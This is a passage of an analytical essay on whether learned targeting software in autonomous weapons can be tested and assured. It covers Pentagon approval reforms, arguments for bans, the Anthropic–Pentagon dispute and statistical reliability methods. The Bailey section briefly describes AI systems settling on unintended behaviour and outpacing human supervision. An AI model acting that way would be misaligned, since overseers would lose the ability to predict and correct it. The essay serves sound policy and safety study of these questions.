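Past performance is also better evidence of how a person will perform than of how a learned component will. A sailor who can tell a ferry from a frigate will probably cope with an unfamiliar fishing boat, but a learned component with a perfect test score may not. Short acknowledges that AI makes decisions somewhat differently from people, and BAE's position at the time was that a human should stay in the loop for key decisions, including the use of lethal force. Short's main example is road traffic, where human drivers cause well over a million deaths a year. Governments count those deaths, but a navy that cannot establish when its software was wrong will have the same trouble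 with its sailors, so it may not know what error rate the software has to beat.

The comparison also assumes that the human has time to think. Critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026). A sailor with four seconds to approve each of the software's choices is a poor test of human judgement.

### Withholding a useful system costs lives

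A base under drone attack may have seconds to respond, and it cannot use a jammer that is still awaiting approval. In 2026, this argument had its clearest effect on American rules for counter-drone equipment. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a memo of 28 September required approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of 5 November required officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

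Much of the reform removes duplication without removing evidence. The Pentagon wants to approve connections to its networks in days or weeks instead of months, but only for systems that have already been tested and validated. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a weapon that has passed one safety review does not need a second for the same setup and purpose, unless a "material change" has introduced a new risk. This makes sense when two services buy the same jammer.

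Learned software fits the rule less easily. Every retraining changes the component's weights, so someone has to judge whether each update is a material change. Frequent updates would make that judgement routine, and a reviewer short of time will be tempted to decide that an update is not material.

The reform also changes who has to justify themselves. An official who denies a request must document the reasons and send them to a joint task force. If the official does nothing for 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office. Lawyers generally get 10 days for their review. These rules correct the old bias towards caution, but they may create a bias towards approval, since an official now has more to explain after a refusal. The memo does not authorise compromises to public safety. In November, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent,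 2026) reported an agreement between agencies with the same aim.

The weak point of the argument is the word "useful", because a force learns whether a system is useful by testing it. A jammer that fails may leave a base no worse off than before, provided the base gave up no other defence for it. Defensive equipment is therefore the best case for early fielding. An armed patrol boat, by contrast, can do harm that would not otherwise have happened.

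### The new command and its delays

Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command applies the same thinking to the whole force. In April, he told Congress about a "sub-unified" command, which ranks lower than the one he later announced. According to Inside Government Contracts, the Pentagon was then requesting about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million. In June, senators proposed a four-star command in their version of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

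Hegseth announced his own version, a four-star command, on 30 September. He wants what he calls "warfighting acquisition", in which operators and entrepreneurs develop equipment together in fast cycles and front-line units get more say over spending (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to make preparations.

At the start of December, the command still did not exist, and Congress has to authorise it by statute. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and aims for initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent reports that if Congress does not act, the project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate the authorities he already has. Myers (2026) writes in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends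 on a bill that may not pass. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects all of Hegseth's latest initiatives to face a long process.

These delays come from law and money rather than from testing. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, counts eight bottlenecks to rapid adoption of AI at the Pentagon. Testing causes delay only when everything else is ready, so a navy that is still waiting for funds or trained crews can test its boats in the meantime.

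### How long a test is worth

When everything else is ready, the navy has to weigh the harm from releasing a system untested against the harm from delaying it for testing. Suppose a fleet of patrol boats would cause 200 units of harm if the navy released it untested, and 60 if the navy tested and corrected it first, where a unit might be one serious casualty. Until the new boats arrive, crewed boats do the same job with heavier losses, so each month of delay adds 20 units of harm.

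Testing saves 140 units, but each month of it loses 20. Testing is therefore worth the wait only if it takes less than seven months (140 ÷ 20).

The answer depends on how much the navy loses from each month of delay. At 5 units a month, it could test for 28 months before waiting left it worse off, but at 40 it could test for only three and a half. War raises these losses, and a navy at peace may lose very little by waiting, unless the delay tempts somebody to attack. Hegseth's instruction to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" in effect assumes wartime losses from delay at all times.

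A test can also be worthwhile as a whole and still go on too long. If the first two months of testing remove 110 units of harm and the next four remove only 30, the navy should stop after two, because waiting another four months causes 80 units of harm. Supporters of speed are right to ask how much harm the next month of testing will remove.

The example also assumes that the harm comes early, before the navy can find and correct the flaws. If the 200 units were spread evenly over four years, as a series of navigation faults might be, they would come to about 4 a month, far less than the 20 a month caused by waiting. The navy would then do better to release every boat at once and correct flaws as they appeared. The case for testing first therefore depends on harm that is sudden or irreversible, such as a shared flaw that makes the fleet fire on ferries in its first week.

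The example also adds together harms that fall on different people. Delay mostly hurts the navy's own sailors, while early release may hurt ferry passengers who had no say in the decision. A government might reasonably weigh those harms differently, which would move the break-even point.

### Early use within narrow limits

The navy can also release a few boats under tight restrictions while it keeps testing. Assume these boats do half the job, so delay causes 10 units of harm a month instead of 20, and that the boats themselves cause 20 units of harm during the test period.

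| Choice | Cost of delay | Harm from the new boats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything now | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Test for six months, then release | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Test for eight months, then release | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| Limited use during six months of testing, then release | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Limited use during eight months of testing, then release | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Limited use does better here than either releasing every boat immediately or keeping them all in port. With limited use, testing can take twelve months, rather than seven, before immediate release does as well. If the test takes six months, limited use is better than keeping every boat in port as long as the restricted boats cause fewer than 60 units of harm.

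The counter-drone memo already lets officials grant interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when testing supports a judgement that the risk is low or manageable. For the patrol boats, such an approval might cover ten boats in one marked lane, in daylight, for 90 days, with a sailor in control of the gun. It would also fit NSPM-11, the June presidential memorandum. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the outcomes and take corrective action.

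Limited use still requires some evidence in advance. The navy has to know that the restrictions will hold and that the boats will do little harm within them. What it learns in daylight may not apply at night, so each extension of the limits needs its own test.

A temporary approval can also be hard to end. Once the navy has sent its crewed boats elsewhere, withdrawing the new ones would leave the strait unguarded, and stopping will look riskier every month. The navy should therefore decide before the first patrol what would end the approval, such as two ferries labelled hostile in one month, and keep enough crewed boats nearby to take over.

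## The case that some uses cannot be assured at all

A temporary approval for ten patrol boats makes sense only if the navy can learn from trials and early patrols how the boats will behave. Some people think navies cannot learn enough about certain uses and should give them up rather than manage the risk. They disagree about what to give up. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. The engineer M. L. Cummings wants to keep generative AI away from every weapon. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refuses only for now, because it considers today's models too unreliable.

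### Weapons with unpredictable effects

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting all others. States have discussed such rules in Geneva for years without agreeing on a treaty.

The argument for banning unpredictable weapons starts from a commander's duty to weigh the expected civilian harm of an attack against its military advantage before ordering it. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told* reports that a witness told members of the House of Lords that autonomous weapons make it extremely difficult to control where and when an attack happens, and therefore to anticipate collateral damage. A commander who has no idea what to expect cannot weigh harm against advantage,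 even if the attack happens to turn out well. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the British weapons policy organisation Article 36, adds that opacity makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the outcome.

Gunners cannot predict exactly where an artillery shell will land, but they know roughly how shells scatter around the aiming point, so they can estimate the danger to a house 200 metres away. If the errors of the patrol boat's recognition software depend on which vessels happen to sail past, nobody knows how those errors are distributed. "Unpredictable" in the ICRC's sense therefore has to mean that the range of likely effects is unknown, and whether it is known depends on the operating envelope as well as the weapon.

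### Bailey's argument from opacity

Mark Bailey, who chairs the cyber intelligence and data science department at the US National Intelligence University, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than missing test data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization* (Bailey, 2023) describes three problems.

Bailey calls the first **explainability**. People predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, which works because human minds are alike. Neural networks are not like human minds, so this habit misleads people. Bailey compares a human driver with a self-driving car, each forced to choose between hitting a child and crashing. The driver can give reasons for a jury to judge, but nobody can extract comparable reasons from the millions of adjusted numbers in the car's neural network.

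The second is **alignment**. Training rewards a system for doing well in its training environment, and the system may settle into behaviour that is good enough there but not what the designers intended. Bailey compares this to a beehive. Evolution favours hives in which only the queen reproduces, but worker bees sometimes lay their own eggs, and the hive can get stuck in that less efficient state.

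The third is **control**. Bailey expects AI systems to feed their outputs to other AI systems faster than any human supervisor can follow. A small disturbance in such a network can die out or push the whole network into a new state, and ordinary statistics are poor at predicting which. He accepts that a human who approves each result can contain the risk while each system does only one task, but he thinks this arrangement will not last. He concludes that the world needs norms to "severely restrict" uses such as lethal autonomous weapons.

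The explainability problem alone doesn't support his conclusion, because people can predict things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. They could rely on experience because human bodies hardly change from decade to decade, whereas an enemy changes on purpose. The control problem is more serious for weapons, since a navy that tests each machine separately learns little about what happens when hundreds of them react to one another and to the enemy's machines.

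Bailey's evidence is thin, however. He cites a chatbot built on GPT-3 that encouraged a patient to commit suicide during a controlled study, and an image generator that produced a grotesque woman no one had requested. These cases show that such systems can behave in ways their makers did not expect, but not how often a targeting system would do so. A review of Bailey's 2025 book *Unknowable Minds* in Strategic Studies Quarterly also calls some of his arguments speculative and short of empirical grounding.

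### Keeping generative models away from weapons

Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, makes a more specific proposal in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. The paper calls for a moratorium on generative AI that controls, directs or guides any weapon. The moratorium would last until engineers can predict "hallucinations", the answers that a generative model makes up in whole or in part.

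Cummings sorts the work of an autonomous machine into four levels, each involving more uncertainty than the one below. A drone needs skill to stay in balanced flight and rules to survey an area and take pictures. It needs knowledge when no rule fits, as when a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone in 2023 and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and its remote operators could not react in time. The top level is expertise, which she illustrates with an Iraqi factory that American forces bombed in 1991. A sign in English labeled it a baby milk factory, the Americans said it made biological weapons, and people still argue about which was true.

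Conventional automation handles the two lower levels well. Developers want generative models to replace human judgement at the upper two. Cummings thinks this is backwards, because a component that makes things up adds uncertainty where there is already the most. In her view, human supervision doesn't solve the problem, because frequent false reports overload operators, who may then follow the machine without question.

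Part of her evidence is out of date. She reports that GPT-4 planned successfully on its own in only about 12 percent of attempts and that generative models struggle with mathematics, but newer models are far better at both. She also says neural networks give different outputs each time they run on the same input. That is often true of generative models, because developers usually set them to pick among likely words at random, but a trained image classifier normally gives the same image the same label each time. It is harder to predict how the classifier will label an image it has never seen.

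Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, show why with a toy example. They fit a curve through 11 points sampled from a parabola with small measurement errors. The fitted curve follows the parabola where the points are close together but drifts away from it across a wide gap between two points. It still returns a value for every input in the gap, with nothing to mark the value as a guess.

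Better models therefore weaken Cummings's argument but do not refute it, because she asks for predictable errors rather than rare ones. A navy can set a useful operating envelope only if it knows when the software is likely to make errors. Suppose the patrol boat's software gets 100 of every 10,000 vessels wrong, and 90 of those errors involve the 500 vessels it meets in fog. If the boat stays in port on foggy days, the software makes 10 errors among the other 9,500 vessels, or about one in 1,000. If the 100 errors instead fall at random, staying in port on those days removes only about 5 of them, and the rate remains one in 100.

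If the software's error rate were very low, such as one random error per hundred million vessels, nobody would need to know when to expect an error. But the navy would have to show that the rate held in war as well as in trials.

Cummings also answers the objection that a moratorium would stop the technology from maturing. She concedes that simulation alone probably cannot prepare such a system for combat, and that developers learned about "phantom braking", in which self-driving cars stop for objects that aren't there, only once the cars were on real roads. She proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and physical test ranges, so that the public does not bear the risk of the experiment. She notes that drones had 30 years of military development before their first deployment in 1995, while generative AI had none.

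Stadelmann and colleagues agree with much of her account of the problem but propose a different solution. They want military users to understand how such systems fail, stay sceptical of them, and take an active part in decisions. That may suit a planning staff with an hour to spare, but it is harder to see how it would help a sailor who has four seconds to decide.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

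In 2026, a refusal by Anthropic on grounds of reliability led to a court case. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

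The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point for three months in emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January, he told Michael that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. Amodei made his case publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the necessary guardrails did not exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

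Amodei's objection to mass surveillance rested mainly on democratic values, while his objection to autonomous weapons is close to an engineer's. But he named no error rate or test that would change his mind, so an official who wanted to meet the condition could not have told from the statement what to aim for.

The Pentagon's reply was mostly about who decides. Defense Secretary Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label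 the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Michael later gave a second reason in a memo. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he cited Anthropic's ability to alter its models and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

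Supporters of the Pentagon have developed this into a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty" of its own. A commander who fears that a tool may be unavailable during a battle has a real problem, whatever the supplier's motives.

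#### The consequences

Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Two days later, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

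NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum, orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the memorandum permits limited waivers, and that the National Security Agency was still using Anthropic's Mythos model. A supplier that doubts its product's reliability in a weapon can still decline the contract, but it can no longer easily sell the government that product for other work while excluding its use in weapons.

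#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company had no way to access a model once it was deployed. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. That concession helped Anthropic in court, but it suggests that the company's worries about reliability may also apply to the models of rivals that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

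On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) also reported. The court applied a law that defines risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

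On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. For now, one of the two designations is void, but the other remains in force.

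The judges were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, not whether Claude could safely control a weapon. On the safety question, the Pentagon never published evidence against Amodei's claim, and he published little to support it.

### What opponents of a ban reply

The most obvious reply is that nobody sensible would let a chatbot control a weapon. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that evaluators should approve each model for a specific use. A general model might coordinate the work, while specialised functions that testers have approved for one task carry it out. This is a strong argument against banning all AI. The patrol boat's classifier can return only a handful of labels, so engineers can list every kind of mistake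 it can make, while a generative model can produce a plan nobody thought to forbid. Amodei and Cummings could accept most of this, since they object mainly to frontier and generative models. But engineers can't tell from a list of possible mistakes how often the classifier will make them.

The same former official holds that the standard already exists because Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous weapons. A system whose performance cannot be demonstrated should therefore fail without any special ban. That is correct as long as officials apply the directive. But the directive is Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive, and a supplier's contract term would not have depended on the directive.

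Navies have trusted automatic target selection for decades, which is another objection to the claim that it is impossible to assure. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, recounts that weapons have found targets automatically since 1943, when the US Navy's Fido torpedo first homed in on the sound of German submarines. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists current examples: the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system on warships, Patriot air-defence batteries, and the Harpy loitering munition. All can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person approving each shot.

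The group answers that systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace a mistake afterwards, and that they mostly watch the sky or sea for fast-moving threats. Traceable code did not prevent fatal errors by Patriot batteries, but it helped investigators find the causes. The group would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exemptions for time-critical defence. Its proposal would restrict the spread of machine-learning software into cities and ground combat, where the group expects the software to be least reliable, but would not restrict the older weapons.

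Verification is the hardest problem for a treaty. An inspector who boards two patrol boats may find the same hull, radar and gun on both, even if only one needs a sailor's permission to fire. A software update could turn one into the other overnight. Bailey doubts that treaties or export controls can stop the spread of AI as they have slowed that of nuclear weapons, because anyone with some coding knowledge and a powerful enough computer can obtain the algorithms. This doubt is in tension with his call for international norms, although a norm can still restrain governments that care about their reputation or fear retaliation in kind.

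Anthropic's contract had the same weakness on a small scale. The company could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so it relied on the Pentagon's word. A force that gives up a weapon on its own can check its compliance by inspecting its own boats.

### When missing evidence becomes a refusal

Bailey's later work suggests that refusal and assurance are compatible. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose five "gates" that a military AI system should pass before deployment: alignment with the commander's intent, justified confidence from testing, governance, data quality, and the readiness of its human users. They admit that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible and ask for documented testing instead. Their scheme covers narrow systems under human supervision,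 which is probably how Bailey reconciles it with his pessimism about autonomous weapons. Even so, demanding assurance can lead to refusal, because a system that fails a gate stays out of service.

Cummings would lift her moratorium once engineers could predict hallucinations and test systems on proper ranges. Amodei left open the possibility of agreeing once the models were reliable and guardrails existed. Even the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons would not apply to a weapon whose effects people had learned to predict. Each refusal follows from a demand for assurance that the evidence does not meet.

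However, a ban does take the decision away from the risk owner. Under an assurance regime, an official with weak evidence may still approve the armed patrol boat because crewed boats are losing sailors every week. A ban would keep the boat in port even then. The case for accepting the resulting losses is that wartime officials are under pressure to judge weak evidence generously.

Some objections are ethical and don't depend on how reliable the software is. The ICRC's proposal to rule out autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on ethical grounds, and Stadelmann and colleagues want to preserve the human capacity to show mercy. Better tests would not satisfy someone who believes that only a person should decide to kill, even if they showed that the software never mistook a fisherman for a minelayer.

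## Whether testing can show that a learned system is reliable

When a refusal rests on doubts about reliability, the most direct way to settle them is to run the system many times and count the failures. If the failure rate is modest and the system does not change, a navy can find the number of runs it needs with a one-line calculation, but learned weapons rarely meet the conditions that calculation assumes.

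### How many successes are enough

Let p be the probability that the patrol boat's software wrongly labels a civilian vessel "hostile". The chance that it gets n vessels right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the errors are unrelated. The navy wants to rule out an error rate of p or worse, so it chooses n such that software this bad would get through the trial without an error only 5 percent of the time:

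(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, the answer is close to 3 divided by p.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no errors | Time for one boat that meets 100 vessels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 82 years |

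Engineers call this 95 percent confidence. It means that a boat with the unacceptable error rate has a 5 percent chance of passing, so a developer who submitted twenty such boats should expect one to pass. It doesn't mean that a boat that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, though people easily misread it that way.

A clean-run rule also rejects many good boats. Software that errs once in 10,000 vessels is ten times better than a limit of one in 1,000, but it still has a 26 percent chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials. The navy can be more forgiving if it tests for longer. If it allows one error, n has to satisfy

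(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

which comes to about 4,740 trials for a limit of one in 1,000. The good boat's chance of rejection then falls to 8 percent.

The navy has to choose its rule before the test begins. If it plans for 2,995 trials, sees an error, and only then extends the test to 4,740, software with an error rate of one in 1,000 gets two chances to pass. It would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

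Reliability is much harder to show for a large fleet. Five hundred boats that each meet 100 vessels a day meet about 18 million a year. To be 95 percent confident that the fleet will average no more than one error a year, the navy needs 55 million trial encounters without an error, equal to three years of the whole fleet's operation. Fifty trial boats would need 30 years to complete them.

### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

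Regulators of civil aircraft often require critical equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why testing could not show that software met such a requirement. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would still wait an average of 114 years.

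As a shortcut, engineers often test a program, repair each fault they find, and extrapolate the falling failure rate. One experimental program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

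Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, held that the reliability testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. They complained that even sympathetic readers wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), writing from within Dstl, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably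 not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Littlewood and Strigini noted that military requirements are often looser than civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that makes a system harder to trust also protects its users from the enemy. A navy that will tolerate one error in 1,000 can check for that rate with a month of testing. The impossibility results apply to the patrol boats mainly when the navy claims reliability for a whole fleet over many years.

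### What prior evidence adds

A navy usually has some evidence about the boat's reliability before the trial starts. It may have verified part of the software or fielded similar boats, and it could reasonably accept a shorter trial as a result. Bayesian statistics combines such prior evidence with test results, but it requires an analyst to state a probability for every possible error rate, and the analyst may add optimistic assumptions without noticing.

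Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the error rate is no higher than one in 10,000". Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is no higher than a design goal ε. After n trials without an error, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below p is at least

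θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula places all the good cases at the design goal and all the bad ones just above the limit, where they are hardest to detect. With a goal of one in 10,000 and a limit of one in 1,000, it gives these results:

| Prior confidence that the software meets the goal | Clean trials needed for 95 percent confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5,710 |
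| 50 percent | 3,270 |
| 90 percent | 830 |
| 95 percent | 0 |

A well-founded prior can therefore eliminate most of the testing, while a weak one makes the trial longer than the 2,995 encounters in the classical calculation. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. Under the classical method, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90 percent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10 percent sure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise suggests that high prior confidence could reduce the testing such vehicles need to a feasible amount.

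The last row of the table is uncomfortable because an assessor who is confident enough needs no trial at all. The case for reliability then depends on where that confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues would base it largely on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A navy might instead point to its record. If an organisation's last nine projects all succeeded, a standard formula used by Littlewood and Strigini gives the tenth a (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 91 percent, chance of success. But this assumes that the tenth project is similar to the first nine, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A classifier trained on new data for a new sea may have little in common with the nine before it.

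### The conditions behind the formula

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use, that their results are independent, and that the system stays the same.

Observations of different vessels are not independent whenever the vessels share a cause of error. Suppose the boat meets its 3,000 vessels over 30 days, and its software makes mistakes only in a kind of haze that lasts all day. The trial then contains only 30 independent observations. Even if all 30 days pass without a mistake, the haze could still occur on almost one day in ten, and on those days the software might label dozens of ferries hostile.

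More test data won't necessarily raise confidence in a system. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how confidence changes when an assessor has some doubt that test results are independent of one another. As failure-free results accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. This is because a very long run without failures starts to look more like a long period when failures happened to be unlikely than like evidence of good software.

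Salako and Muhammad also studied logs that record that a classifier failed but not how. With such a log, the navy can't tell whether the software called a ferry hostile or missed an attack craft. They found that even deliberately cautious calculations from these logs can be far too optimistic. In one case, an assessor who knew the type of a single failure would need about a thousand times as much further failure-free operation as the vague log implied. In another, no amount would restore 95 percent confidence, because the assessor's prior evidence left open the possibility that good classifiers never make that type of mistake. If so, a single such mistake would mean that the classifier was not a good one.

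**An unchanged system** is equally hard to obtain. Repairing a program may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. Retraining a neural network can change its answers to every image, including images it used to get right. If the navy updates its software every month and a boat needs 30 days to complete 3,000 trials, the navy will replace each version just as the boat finishes testing it.

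### The five percent that nobody tested

**Resemblance to real use** matters most, because a larger trial cannot make up for its absence. Suppose 95 percent of the vessels in the strait are of kinds that appeared in the trial, and 5 percent are of kinds that never did. If the software's error rate is p₁ on the familiar vessels and q on the others, its overall error rate is

0.95p₁ + 0.05q

Trials without errors lower the upper limit on p₁ but give no information about q. Without a further assumption, q could be as high as 1, in which case the software would get every unfamiliar vessel wrong.

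| Clean trials, all with familiar vessels | Upper limit on p₁ | Upper limit on the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.0001% |

The 82 years of extra testing between the second row and the third gain the navy almost nothing. Three hundred clean trials with the unfamiliar vessels would help far more, because they would limit q to 1 percent. Together with the original 3,000 trials, they would lower the overall limit to about 0.15 percent, at slightly less than 95 percent confidence because both limits have to hold.

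q is unlikely to be as high as 1, since a classifier that handles 40 kinds of fishing boat will probably handle most others. If somebody can defend a limit of 10 percent for q, the overall limit drops to about 0.6 percent. That lower limit depends on a judgement about how the software generalises, and the navy should say so. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for each vessel, need a similar assumption that future vessels will resemble past ones.

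The navy may not know that the untested share is 5 percent, but it can estimate the share from the number of kinds of vessel that appeared exactly once in the trial, using a method that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. If 150 of the 3,000 vessels in the trial were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next vessel will be of a new kind is about 150 in 3,000, or 5 percent. The method works for chance variation in the traffic of one strait in one season, but it cannot be used to predict what an enemy will send.

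### Spreading the tests across conditions

Testers can look for unfamiliar cases deliberately instead of waiting for them. Twelve conditions with ten settings each can combine in a trillion ways, but testers may not need to try them all, because many faults need only two conditions to coincide, such as low sun and a wet lens. A well-chosen set of 121 tests includes every pair of settings, and 1,331 tests include every set of three. Such tests would probably expose a classifier that couldn't cope with glare.

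But this works only if faults are that simple and somebody has listed the right twelve conditions. Testing each pair once also gives little information about failure rates. If the software fails in one of every five encounters with low sun and a wet lens, a single test will miss the problem 80 percent of the time. The navy cannot put the 121 results into the sample-size formula either, because rare combinations appear in the set as often as common ones. It would have to estimate an error rate for each group of conditions and weight it by how often that group occurs at sea.

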